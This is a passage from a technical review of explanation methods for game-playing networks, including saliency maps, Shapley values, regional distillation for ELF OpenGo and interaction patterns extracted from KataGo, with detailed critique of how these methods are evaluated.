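These are good results for predicting what chess experts will mark. However, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) note in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that the dataset measures agreement with human reasoning, not fidelity to the program's reasoning. Puri and colleagues also used a program very different from a Go network. Stockfish 10 combined a handwritten evaluation with a search, so its Q-values already reflected the tactics that the experts were marking.

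### What a missing stone does to a Go board

Removing a Go stone can change the status of many others, because every neighbouring chain gains a liberty. Suppose a white chain and a black chain are trying to capture each other, each has three liberties, and it is White's turn. White wins by one move. If the researcher removes another white stone that was filling one of the black chain's liberties, the black chain has four liberties and Black captures the white chain instead, so the removed stone gets credit for the changed status of both chains.

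Removing a stone can also revive a dead group. If a dozen white stones surround a black group that could escape through any gap, removing any one of the twelve saves it. Each white stone therefore gets the value of the whole capture, and the map counts that value twelve times. When a distant stone decides a ladder, the map correctly highlights that stone, but a player who hasn't noticed the ladder won't see why.

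The empty point left by a removed stone also causes problems. If it is Black's turn and the missing stone was black, Black can use a turn to put it back. If the stone was white, Black can occupy the point before White does. SARFA ignores both possibilities when it compares moves, because a move on that point was illegal in the original position. Removing a stone can also make the chosen move illegal. For example, Black might capture a white chain by playing on its last liberty, a point that White surrounds completely. If one of the black stones around the chain is removed, the chain is no longer in atari. Black's move would then capture nothing and have no liberties, so most rules forbid it. SARFA has no Q-value to compare in this case, although the capture depended on the missing stone.

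Removing one stone is roughly equivalent to a pass and barely changes the balance between the colours. The imbalance becomes serious when a test removes many stones of one colour, and Zhou and colleagues introduced a correction for it. Even one missing stone can leave an unrealistic local shape. Strong players almost always answer certain threats, so a board without the answer is unlike any position in the games the network learned from.

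Removing pieces is less of a problem in chess. Captures take single pieces off the board in every game, so a chess program encounters many positions with missing pieces, whereas Go captures remove whole chains, never one stone from the middle of a chain. In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) justifies computing Shapley values for chess pieces by pointing out that chess teachers also remove pieces mentally. In one of his examples, a trapped black rook gets a value of 0.32 and a free white rook gets 0.56, a difference that a coach could explain.

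Removing pieces in chess can create illegal positions, a problem that Go mostly avoids. Spinnato never removes the kings. If the engine rejects a position after a removal, he gives the move to the other side, and if the engine still rejects it, he scores the position as a draw. The draw score is his own convention, but he averages it with the engine's evaluations. He also warns that many of the altered positions could never arise from the game being explained. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) rejects perturbation for chess altogether, because moving even one piece usually changes the nature of a position. This argument applies at least as strongly to Go.

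Blurring a patch of a video game interferes with the game much less than removing a stone does in Go, because the ball stays where it was and is only harder to see. Go has no equivalent to blurring, since a point can't be half occupied.

Researchers can also add stones. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) describes tests that add up to two stones where they should make no difference, usually inside one player's territory. If the program's output changes anyway, the program has made a mistake. Since nobody has a definitive list of equivalent Go positions, the tests use a stronger program, running 800 simulations per position, to check whether the extra stones matter. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces because SARFA can score only what is on the board. It therefore can't show that an empty point matters, which in Go excludes liberties and eyes.

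Testing one stone at a time also misses stones that can substitute for each other. If either of two stones is enough to connect a group, removing only one may have little effect, even if the move would fail with both gone. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each feature separately may produce incorrect maps. Removing pairs as well would reveal that the move depends on the two stones, but a position with 100 stones has 4,950 pairs to test and 161,700 triples.

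### Keeping the altered boards realistic

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often unrealistic inputs lead to wrong explanations. They generated artificial data with 20 features that normally agreed with each other, apart from some noise. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest. They trained a model that identified the outliers perfectly and explained its decisions with Shapley values. An explanation counted as wrong unless those five features received the five highest values. When the calculation filled in missing features without regard to the others, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Filling them in with values that fitted the remaining features greatly reduced the errors.

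This happened because mixing features from different cases created new outliers, and the explanation partly described the model's reaction to these artificial cases. A Go network might react in the same way to a shape with a stone missing. The test somewhat favours the realistic method, because it defines the correct answer by correlations in the data rather than by what the model computed.

For more complicated data, Frye and colleagues propose training a second model, either to fill in the missing features realistically or to predict the first model's average output directly from the remaining features. In Go, this could give an essential stone a score near zero. If White has answered a standard threat, nearly every plausible position with the other stones in place includes White's answer. When that stone is removed, the generator would put it back, and the network's output would hardly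 change.

Frye and colleagues show that the realistic method gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on realistic inputs, however differently they behave on other inputs. They consider this an advantage because it prevents a model from hiding its use of a sensitive attribute. They retrained an income predictor to suppress its dependence on sex, and it still made the same predictions in 98.5% of cases. The ordinary Shapley value for sex dropped to zero, while the realistic version barely changed. They also show that for a perfect model, the realistic values describe how informative each feature is about the outcome. For a very strong Go network, they would therefore reflect which stones tend to accompany a win more than how the network uses those stones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the practical objection that somebody must also verify the second model.

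### Testing what a map suggests

People can draw wrong conclusions about a program even from an accurate saliency map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing programs. Forty used the map to support an explanation of the program's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested at all, such as one paper's claim that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

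Atrey and colleagues then tested several such explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good programs often dig a tunnel through it. Maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the program has learned to aim there. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the researchers shift the wall sideways or mirror the whole scene. Instead, the strength of the highlight depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

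In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues manipulated the score display in four ways. These changes worsened the program's play by different amounts but hardly changed the score's saliency, and the two effects were at most weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27). They also found no meaningful relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, although nearby enemies looked more salient to an observer.

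The Breakout map may still have been accurate about the pixels, because the program could have been sensitive to that part of the screen without having any general idea of a tunnel. In Amidar, the map correctly marked the score as important, since play deteriorated when the score changed. The error was in inferring what the program was doing from which areas mattered. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment. They recommend that each hypothesis name the highlighted concept, what the program has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should follow.

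The MiniGo position could be treated this way, with the hypothesis that the program recognises four capturable white stones and plays to capture them. A researcher could move the same formation to another corner, or give the white stones an escape route, and check whether the move and the highlights change accordingly. Puri and colleagues report no such test. Removing a stone is itself what Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention, because it changes other relevant things along with its target.

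Huber and colleagues answered part of the criticism by testing maps against the programs' outputs. They compared five perturbation methods on four Atari games. One test replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which should change a faithful map. Maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the output layer was randomised. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this, which supports Puri and colleagues' complaint about scores that mix all the actions.

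In the other test, Huber and colleagues started from a completely covered screen and uncovered the pixels in order of saliency. If the map is right, the program's preference for its original action should return quickly. With black as the covering colour, SARFA was the best method for the chosen action in three of the four games. In Pac-Man it scored 1.70, against 0.06 for random maps. With random noise as the covering, it scored −0.74, worse than the −0.22 for random maps. When SARFA used noise to make its own maps, its performance on the noise test recovered, but on black screens it did about as badly as random maps. A saliency map therefore describes sensitivity to one kind of change to the input. In Go, a map made by removing stones can pass a test that also removes stones, yet reveal little about how the network would react if the stones were somewhere else.

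Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that earlier methods often confuse what a program does, what happens as a result, and what the program predicts will happen. In Go, these would be the move, the course of the game and the value network's estimate. They also criticise Greydanus and colleagues' method and SARFA for lacking the guarantees of Shapley values. Those guarantees do not specify how to hide a stone.

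In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) address the lack of correct answers by rebuilding the Atari console as software whose every operation is known and through which gradient-based attribution methods can run. The software reproduces all 64 supported games pixel for pixel. So far they have demonstrated the approach on the path from the joystick to the screen. It provides correct answers about the console rather than about a neural network that plays on it.

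The rules of a board game can sometimes determine which squares an explanation should highlight. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studies a network trained to produce legal moves in Othello, where a move is legal only if it traps enemy discs in a line. The researchers altered the network's internal record of each square, rather than the input, and measured the effect on the predicted move. The resulting maps highlighted exactly the squares that made the move legal. Maps for a second network, trained on championship games, also highlighted many other squares, and the rules don't determine which of those are correct.

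*STACHE* (2025) searches for the smallest change to a situation that makes a program choose a different action, instead of producing a map. It also identifies the range of similar situations in which the choice stays the same. In Go, the smallest change might be removing two stones when either one alone is enough to support the original move, which removing stones one at a time would miss. The result would still depend on which changes the researcher allows, but it would include the move the program chooses instead, and a player could set up both positions on a board and play them out.

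## Approximating the network with smaller networks that see one region

A new stone works together with stones already on the board, and testing every combination of stones would take far too long. Ling and colleagues narrow the search in two stages. They train additional networks that each receive only part of the board, use them to find the region where the new stone has most of its effect, and then trace that effect to individual stones.

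They apply this to ELF OpenGo's value network, which has 20 blocks of two convolutional layers each. A convolutional layer calculates new signals for every point from the signals at that point and its neighbours.

### Training the regional networks

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which here is the value network. Ling and colleagues cut four overlapping squares of 13 by 13 points from the corners of the board. For each square, a student learns to predict the teacher's score for the whole board from the stones inside the square. Training minimises the squared difference between the two scores. Ling and colleagues don't expect a perfect match, because each student receives less than half of the board. They also train another set of students on nine overlapping squares of 10 by 10 points.

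Each student receives only one region of the board but has the same layers as the teacher, apart from the output. The four 13 by 13 students share all their parameters, so they are one network applied four times, with each square rotated to put the corner of the board at the top left.

The student networks take two grids as input, one for the white stones and one for the black. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, AlphaGo Zero's network takes 17: the positions of each colour over the last eight moves, and one grid showing whose turn it is. The students' input doesn't include whose turn it is, although this can decide whether a group lives or dies.

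The method then approximates the teacher's score ŷ by a weighted sum of the students' outputs:

ŷ ≈ α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + α₃y₃ + α₄y₄

The weights α differ from position to position. A further network calculates them from all four squares together. Its training compares what happens when the new stone is added, and minimises

(Δŷ − Σ αᵢ × Δyᵢ)²

summed over the training positions. Δŷ is the change in the teacher's score and Δyᵢ the change in the output of student i. The significance of region i for the new stone is

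sᵢ = |αᵢ × Δyᵢ|

Suppose White plays near the centre, where all four squares overlap, and the teacher's score for White rises by 0.50. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Region | Weight α | Change in student's output Δy | α × Δy | Significance s | Share of total s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Upper right | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 25% |
| Lower left | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 8% |
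| Lower right | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Total | | | 0.50 | 0.60 | 100% |

The upper left is the most significant region, even though the lower-right student's output changed more. In the lower left, the new stone counts against White, but the significance doesn't show this because it has no sign.

Other weights would fit this position just as well. Weights of 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 also give a sum of 0.50, but they make the lower right the only region with any significance. The weighting network has to learn one rule for all positions, so its weights can't be set freely for each one. But the training objective alone doesn't favour either set of weights, and Ling and colleagues do not report whether a retrained weighting network would give the most weight to the same regions.

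For many moves, the coordinates alone determine which region is chosen. A student's output can change only if the new stone lies inside its square. The central 49 points lie in all four of the large squares, but 168 points lie in just two and 144 in only one. Those 144 points are 40% of the board and include the usual opening moves in the corners. After a move on any of them, the other three regions have a significance of zero.

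### From a region to its stones

The second stage uses the most significant 13 by 13 square and the most significant 10 by 10 square. Ling and colleagues analyse the students for these two squares, as well as the teacher.

They begin by estimating how much each unit inside a network contributes to its output. The output has a contribution of 1, and the calculation works backwards from there, layer by layer. A unit's activation o is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant b. If input j supplies the amount xⱼwⱼ, it receives this part of the unit's contribution C:

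Cⱼ = C × xⱼwⱼ / (o + max(−b, 0))

For example, a unit with a contribution of 0.2 might receive 3.0 from one input and 1.0 from another, with a constant of −2.0. Its activation is 2.0 and the denominator is 4.0, so the inputs receive shares of 0.15 and 0.05. If an input feeds several units, its contribution is the sum of its shares from each. Units with an activation of zero or less pass nothing on.

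Followed all the way down, this would give each stone's contribution to the score, regardless of the new stone. To isolate the new stone's partners, Ling and colleagues run the network with and without it and keep only part of each unit's contribution:

C̃ = C × |o − o_before| / o if o is positive, and 0 otherwise

A unit keeps none of its contribution if its activation stays the same. If the new stone raises a unit's activation from 0.5 to 2.0, the unit keeps three quarters of its contribution. The calculation then traces these reduced contributions back to the stones. A stone gets a high value if it feeds the same units that the new stone changed, whether it supports the new stone or is under attack from it.

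Ling and colleagues repeat this for the first, third, fifth and seventh convolutional layers and add the results. They normalise the maps for the two students and the teacher and sum all three to get the final map, so the explanation includes the teacher's own map as well as those of its approximations.

The formula treats some changes inconsistently. A unit's contribution is roughly proportional to its activation, so what it keeps is roughly proportional to the size of the change. A unit that falls from 2.0 to 0.1 counts almost as much as one that rises from zero to 2.0. But a unit that falls all the way to zero counts for nothing. If it had detected room for a white eye, it would vanish from the map precisely when Black's move had destroyed that eye completely. (One sentence in the paper defines the two runs the other way round, in which case the map would lose the patterns that a move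 creates.)

The choice of early layers also favours stones near the move. In networks of AlphaGo Zero's design, each layer combines neighbourhoods of three by three points, so a unit in the nth layer depends on stones up to n lines away. Two stones can therefore affect the same unit only if they are within two lines of each other for the first layer, six for the third, ten for the fifth and fourteen for the seventh. A stone two lines from the move can receive value from all four layers, a stone twelve lines away can receive it only from the seventh, and a stone that stops a ladder from fifteen lines away receives none, even on the teacher's own map.

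### Agreement with strong players

Ling and colleagues asked four-dan players to label how strongly each stone related to the new move, whether as a partner or an opponent. They scaled the labels to add up to 1, did the same with the absolute values on the map, and compared the two distributions. The Jaccard similarity was 0.3633.

The paper gives no formula for the Jaccard similarity. The usual version for distributions adds up the smaller of the two values for each stone and divides by the sum of the larger values. Each distribution sums to 1, so these two sums total 2, and a similarity of 0.3633 means that the smaller values add up to 2 × 0.3633 / 1.3633, or 0.53. About 53% of the map's weight therefore coincided with the players' labels, and the other 47% went to stones that the players gave less weight than the map did.

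Whether 53% is good depends on how well a trivial map would do, such as one that gives every stone equal weight. If there are only five stones and a player labels them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, a map that gives each stone 0.2 overlaps with the labels by 70%. If there are 60 stones and the player divides the weight equally among six of them, the uniform map overlaps by only 10%. Ling and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

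The most important one to try would be distance from the new stone. Players tend to discuss a move by referring to what is around it, and the method favours nearby stones by construction. In each of the three positions that the main paper illustrates with players' comments, all the stones discussed are within five lines of one another. A map that faded with distance might have matched the labels as well as the network's map.

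It would also help to know how well the players agreed with each other, which Ling and colleagues don't report. If two four-dan players typically overlap by 50%, the map is as close to a player as another player would be, but if they overlap by 85%, it falls well short. The paper also doesn't give the number of players or positions behind the average. Puri and colleagues had a firmer basis for their chess comparison because they scored rival methods on the same labels.

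The players also rated the maps directly, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (perfect). The average was 3.7, between "acceptable" and "good". They had no competing map to rate, so it's hard to say how much of that score is due to the method.

Some of the players' comments are quite specific. In one position, they said a white stone has a high value because Black's new stone is about to capture it, and a black stone has one because it helps the new stone escape encirclement. In another, they said a black stone works with the new one to split White's stones into two groups, which Black may later attack. These comments are sensible, but the players were explaining values that the map had already assigned, and a strong player can find some relationship between a new stone and almost any stone near it. The study could have controlled for this by showing the players maps with the values shuffled among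 nearby stones and checking whether they found those harder to explain.

The signs of the values are even harder to test. One would expect a white stone to lower Black's chances, but some white stones had positive values for Black. Ling and colleagues suggest that such a stone may be ineffective where it stands, making it a wasted move. This is possible, but it means either sign can be explained after the fact. Their comparison with the players' labels used only absolute values, so it did not test the signs.

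### No correct answer to compare with

Ling and colleagues expected the maps to be close to the players' analysis but not identical, since Go has no established correct explanations to compare with and, they write, human logic is usually not the only correct explanation. They also chose not to push the maps towards concepts that people recognise, because doing so in earlier work on images had produced "beautiful but biased" pictures. That was a good decision if the aim is to find knowledge that players lack.

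Agreement between the map and the players' labels counts in the method's favour, but disagreement may mean that the network has learned something the players don't know. No score could therefore count clearly against the method.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People can't tell whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, since they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model. Comparing explanations with human labels of what the model ought to consider has the same problem, because both methods measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Their argument is about language software, but it applies at least as well to a program that plays better than the people labelling its positions.

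They describe an alternative called erasure, which involves deleting the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Ling and colleagues' maps concern how a stone relates to the new move, so the test needs a small adjustment. A researcher could remove one older stone and measure whether the new stone still changes the teacher's score by as much as before. Repeating this for 100 older stones takes 202 runs of the value network. The test has the usual problems of masked boards, but it would compare the map with the network rather than with people.

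Some researchers would not accept an erasure test as proof that an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their results vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves do not expect any explanation to be faithful in every case, and they recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular kinds of input.

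### What a regional student can show

The obvious measurement of this kind is how closely the students match the teacher, which Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity. Ling and colleagues do not report it, although it could have been one of their most useful results. If a student that saw only a 10 by 10 square of points predicted the teacher's reaction to a move almost perfectly, that would be evidence that the reaction depended mostly on local stones. A large error would suggest that something further away mattered.

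Ladders are the clearest case where a student must fail. Suppose a ladder starts in the upper left and continues beyond the student's square. On half of the training boards with these local stones, the ladder works and the teacher's score is 1.0. On the other half, a distant black stone stops it and the score is −2.0. Training on squared error pushes the student towards the average, −0.5, which is wrong for all of these boards. The same averaging happens in quieter positions, so a student's output partly reflects what usually stands on the rest of the board given the local stones.

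The weighting network makes errors harder to use as evidence, because its input covers the whole board. It could learn to lower the weight of the upper-left region whenever a distant stone stops the ladder. The weighted sum would then be accurate, but the method would still assign the whole effect to the upper left. A researcher would have to check how the weights respond to distant stones before treating a good fit as proof that a move's effect is local.

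A map that misses a ladder could still be faithful to the teacher, because the teacher may have missed the ladder too. *ELF OpenGo* reports that the program never fully mastered ladders. On 100 ladder scenarios, it still made mistakes late in training, even with 6,400 playouts per move instead of 1,600. If the distant stone that decides the ladder did not affect the teacher's value estimate, a faithful map should give that stone no weight. Removing the stone and running the teacher again would show whether it affected the estimate.

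A student may match the teacher's scores closely but compute them differently. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the internal components that the language model GPT2 and a smaller student, DistilGPT2, needed to continue a sequence of numbers. The student relied more heavily on fewer components, combined functions that the teacher kept separate, and had no counterpart to the teacher's component for detecting repeated elements. Two other pairs of models showed similar changes. Those students had to fit the task into fewer parameters, whereas Ling and colleagues' Go students keep the teacher's layers. But the Go students have a stronger reason to work differently, because they lack most of the teacher's input.

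*Circuit Distillation* (2025) attributes the problem to training the student only on its teacher's outputs, which leaves the student to work out for itself how to perform the task. The paper proposes also training the student's internal components to behave like the corresponding ones in the teacher, and finds that this can transfer mechanisms as well as answers. For a regional Go student, this could work only for components that respond to local shapes, because the student cannot be trained to copy a unit that depends on stones outside its square.

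The second-stage map for the teacher avoids this problem because it uses the original network's activations. Ling and colleagues add it to the two student maps, so a reader of the final picture can't tell whether a bright stone mattered to the value network or only to a student. The appendix shows maps at different scales next to the players' labels, but the similarity score applies to the combined map. Zhou and colleagues, whose senior author also led the earlier study, later measured interactions directly on KataGo's value network, without students, and asked professional players to interpret them.

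## Extracting patterns of stones from KataGo

Zhou and colleagues wanted to find shapes that a player could learn, so they needed more than a separate value for each stone. They used KataGo's value network to score a position many times with different combinations of stones removed, then looked for a short list of patterns that would reproduce the scores. Each pattern is an interaction with a sizeable effect. An AND interaction takes effect only when all of its stones are present, while an OR interaction takes effect when at least one is.

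### Ten stones and 1,024 boards

KataGo produced the positions by playing against itself on a full-sized board. In each position, Zhou and colleagues selected five white and five black stones and kept the others as a fixed background. They ran the value network on all 1,024 boards that result from masking different subsets of the ten selected stones. The number of boards doubles with each additional selected stone, so twenty stones would have taken about a million evaluations per position.

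The fixed background keeps the boards fairly realistic, since even the emptiest is missing only ten stones. But it also affects which patterns appear. Suppose White needs stones a, b and d to kill a black group. If d is in the background, a and b look like a two-stone pattern. If instead either a or d alone can connect two white groups, and d is in the background, a seems to contribute nothing.

The choice of the ten also matters because the same pair of stones, a and b, could get a different value in the same position if the other eight selected stones were different. Their unfitted AND interaction comes from four boards, all of which lack those eight stones. In a position with 50 stones of each colour, there are more than four trillion ways to select five white and five black ones. Zhou and colleagues give no rule for the selection and don't compare the patterns from different selections,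 so nobody knows how many would reappear.

### Why a few patterns might be enough

The hope that a short list will do comes from a theorem about neural networks in general. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network has few sizeable AND interactions if it meets three conditions:

- Interactions above some order M have no effect.
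- The average output, measured from the output with everything masked, never falls as more inputs become visible.
- The average output doesn't drop too steeply as inputs disappear. When the number of visible inputs goes from m down to m′, it stays above (m′/m)^p times its previous value, for some constant p. With p = 1, for example, half of the inputs must preserve at least half of the output.

These conditions suit a network that recognises things, because a picture of a dog usually becomes harder to recognise as more of it is hidden. Ren and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, treating ten words of each sentence as inputs. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition. Depending on the model, sentences averaged 29 to 51 sizeable interactions out of 1,024, well below the theoretical limits, which averaged 184 to 293. Sentences that violated the second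 condition had more interactions, averaging 43 to 80. So the condition seems to matter, but the interactions were still fairly sparse without it.

In Go, removing a black stone usually helps White. Suppose each of the five white stones adds 0.5 to the advantage score and each of the five black stones subtracts 0.5. The average score over all boards with a given number of the ten stones is always zero, which meets the second condition only trivially. The theorem gives no useful limit in this case, because its limit gets looser as positive and negative interactions of the same order cancel, and here they cancel completely. If the black stones have more effect than the white ones, the average falls as stones are added, and the condition fails.

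The condition on order is also doubtful for Go, because the rules create effects that depend on many inputs at once. To capture a chain with seven liberties, the opponent has to fill all seven, and the result of a capturing race between two chains depends on the full count of liberties. Ren and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that an effect which depends on 100 inputs at once would usually be an overfitted pattern, because masking any one of them would destroy it. When they compared their limit with measurements, they set M to nine, which for ten inputs excludes only the interaction of all ten.

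The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect sparse patterns in a Go network, and the case for them depends on Zhou and colleagues' measurements.

### Fitting the patterns to the scores

Ten stones have 1,023 possible AND interactions and the same number of OR interactions. The fit described earlier looks for the combination with the smallest total strength by adjusting a number p_T for each masked board T, which moves part of the board's score between the AND and OR effects. For KataGo, Zhou and colleagues also let the fit adjust a second number, q_T, which changes the score itself by up to 0.38 in either direction:

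v_and(T) = ½[v(T) + q_T] + p_T

v_or(T) = ½[v(T) + q_T] − p_T

Zhou and colleagues describe q_T as unavoidable noise that no interaction can reasonably explain. It covers irregularities in how the network scores these boards, not measurement error, since each score comes from a fixed calculation. Treating these irregularities as noise is a judgement about what is worth explaining. The allowance is not tiny, since a change of 0.38 in an even position raises White's chance of winning from 50% to 59%.

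They set the allowance at 1% of the average strength of the strongest 1% of interactions, calculated before the fit. That average must therefore have been about 38. An advantage score of 38 would mean odds of more than 10¹⁶ to one, which no set of ten stones could be worth, so these interactions must cancel one another almost entirely when added up.

Interactions this large can come from modest irregularities in the scores. An AND interaction of m stones adds and subtracts 2^m scores. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2^(m/2) × σ, which is 4σ for four stones and 32σ for ten. Random scatter of little more than one unit would be enough to make the strongest 1% of interactions average 38. Ren and colleagues derive this growth of noise, as do Zhou and colleagues, and it is the reason for including q_T.

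In the first experiment, the fit left 80% to 85% of the interactions with negligible effects. But most of the remaining patterns involved many stones. Zhou and colleagues regard such patterns as specific to one position and of little use to a player who wants shapes that recur in other games.

### When one colour has too many stones

Zhou and colleagues say the large patterns come from boards with unequal numbers of black and white stones. Removing stones in every possible combination produces many such boards. The difference k, the number of selected white stones minus the number of black ones, runs from −5 to 5. They averaged the advantage score over all boards with the same k and found that it levels off when k is large in either direction. They call this saturation and attribute it to KataGo's training, because real games have similar numbers of stones of each colour.

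Some levelling off would be natural even with different training. Raising the chance of winning from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the advantage score, but learning the difference would barely reduce the network's training loss.

Saturation produces interactions even when the stones form no shape. Suppose the first two white stones on the board add 1.0 each, whichever stones they are, and further white stones add nothing.

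| White stones on the board | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AND interaction of each set of this size | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

Each set of three stones gets −1 to cancel the third stone's individual effect. The set of four then gets +2, because its four subsets of three subtract too much. The corrections keep growing with the number of stones, although they only describe a limit on the score.

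In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues instead approximate the curve by a quadratic and derive from it that interactions grow with their order. This is a mistake, because a quadratic curve creates no interactions above pairs. If the scores in the table were 1.0, 1.8, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.0, for instance, each pair would get −0.2 and every larger set zero. Their conclusion can still be right for a curve that bends more sharply, as the table shows.

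To correct for saturation, they subtract a number that depends only on k:

u(T) = v(T) − a_k

Each of the eleven values a_k starts as the average score for that k. The fit then adjusts them together with p_T and q_T to reduce the total strength of the interactions. In the example, subtracting the score curve leaves zero for every board, and the false patterns disappear.

An extra white stone is usually good for White, and the correction also removes this general benefit because a_k includes it. If a typical extra white stone adds 0.5 and a particular one adds only 0.3, that stone gets −0.2 after the correction, even though White would be worse off without it.

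The correction lowers the Shapley values of all five white stones and raises those of all five black stones by the same amount. The total doesn't change, because k is zero both when all ten stones are present and when none are. The values still rank stones of the same colour correctly, but their signs no longer show whether a stone helps White. This problem doesn't arise for coalitions of two or more stones if a_k rises steadily with k, because such a rise creates no joint effects.

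The adjustments are least constrained on the most lopsided boards. Only one board has all five white stones and no black stones, so a₅ can change that board's score without affecting any other. Ten boards have k = 4, compared with 252 for k = 0. Zhou and colleagues limit q_T to 0.38 but set no limit on a_k.

They also suggest an extra penalty on interactions of six to ten stones. There are 386 of these among the AND interactions: 210 of six stones, 120 of seven, 45 of eight, 10 of nine and one of ten. The penalty adds their strength five more times to the total to be minimised. In the formula as printed, the factor of five applies only to the AND interactions, while the large OR interactions count once more, perhaps because a bracket is missing. It is also unclear whether the reported results include this penalty or only the correction for saturation.

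### How sparse is sparse?

Zhou and colleagues applied the revised method to 50 positions and found that more than 90% of the interactions had small effects. On average, interactions among many stones were much weaker than with the original method. A typical position still had about 100 to 250 patterns, which they concede is too many to teach.

That is a lot compared with other networks. In the Go study, a pattern counts if it is more than 15% as strong as the strongest interaction in the position. Ren and colleagues used a 5% threshold for the language models, which lets in weaker interactions, and still found only 29 to 51. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) reports about 20 to 80 per input. The Go study has twice as many candidates as the language-model experiment because it includes OR interactions, but KataGo's scores still seem to need more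 patterns.

The 90% figure also needs a baseline. The fit uses 2,046 interactions to reproduce the score differences between 1,023 boards and the board without any of the ten stones. For any set of scores, even random ones, some solution of minimum total strength has at most 1,023 nonzero interactions. Half of the interactions can therefore be zero even if the network has no structure.

The threshold makes random scores look even sparser. If the 1,024 scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, roughly 70% of the AND interactions would fall below 15% of the strongest one before any fitting, because the random effects of the largest sets are much stronger than the rest. If Zhou and colleagues used the same threshold in their first experiment, 80% to 85% is not far above what noise alone would give.

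The revised method's result of more than 90% is better, but the method also has more values to adjust. It adjusts 1,024 values of p_T, 1,024 of q_T and eleven of a_k to simplify the explanation of 1,024 scores. Zhou and colleagues do not report a comparison with shuffled scores, so it is unclear how much of the sparsity comes from KataGo.

As a different check, they plot how closely the interactions reproduce the network's scores on all 1,024 boards of a position. The match is good, and they take it as evidence that AND and OR interactions can explain the network's output. But the printed formula for the reproduced score adds up all the interactions, including the small ones, so the sum must equal the score that went into the fit. Once a_k is added back, only the q adjustments can cause an error, and that error can't exceed 0.76 (0.38 for the board itself and 0.38 for the board without the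 ten stones).

A close match using only the 100 to 250 strongest patterns would be real evidence. The plot may show this, but the formula doesn't restrict the sum to those patterns, and Zhou and colleagues give no average error.

Leaving out the small interactions could change the score considerably. Suppose a position has 1,850 of them, with a typical strength of 0.05 and random signs. Each is negligible alone, but together they would typically change the score of the full board by about 2, enough to turn an even position into one that White wins 88% of the time. Real interactions may cancel out more than random ones would, so the number to look for is the error when only the strongest patterns are used.

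### Finding simple patterns or imposing them

The large interactions are weaker in the revised results, but this alone doesn't show that KataGo relies on small shapes, because a fit that favours simple patterns will produce simpler ones than a fit that doesn't. Whether the weaker interactions support that conclusion depends on how the fit weakened them.

Moving effects between AND and OR interactions can shorten the list without changing any score, as it did for the two connecting stones earlier. But it can't remove an interaction of all ten stones. For the full set of ten, the AND interaction minus the OR interaction equals the sum of all 1,024 scores with alternating signs, and p_T cancels out. If the combined strength of these two interactions is less than the size of that sum, the fit must have changed the scores through q_T or a_k.

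An interaction of 38 among ten stones disappears if each score shifts by only 0.037 in whichever direction reduces the interaction. In an even position, that shift is less than one percentage point, and it is a tenth of what the fit allows. This supports Zhou and colleagues' decision not to take the largest patterns seriously, since no player could use an effect that such small changes would erase.

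The same allowance is more of a concern for small patterns. Half of each q_T goes into the AND part. The AND interaction of four stones combines 16 scores, so it can shift by up to 16 × 0.19, or about 3. For comparison, the four attributions in the main text that puzzled the professional players range from −1.71 to 1.34. The fit is unlikely to produce a shift as large as 3, because all 16 adjustments would have to reach their limits and shift the interaction in the same direction. But Zhou and colleagues don't report how large the adjustments were, so a reader can't tell how much of a pattern's value comes from the network and how much from the allowance.

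The extra penalty also weakens large patterns that are real. Suppose five white stones trap a chain of two black stones, and this is worth 1.0 to White only if all seven stones are on the board. If either black stone were missing, the other would have an extra liberty and escape. The fit can reduce the pattern's strength to 0.62 by scoring every board with all seven stones 0.38 lower. The extra penalty gives this reduction six times the weight of the same reduction in a pattern of five stones or fewer. The resulting list is easier to teach, but it understates one of the most basic relationships in Go.

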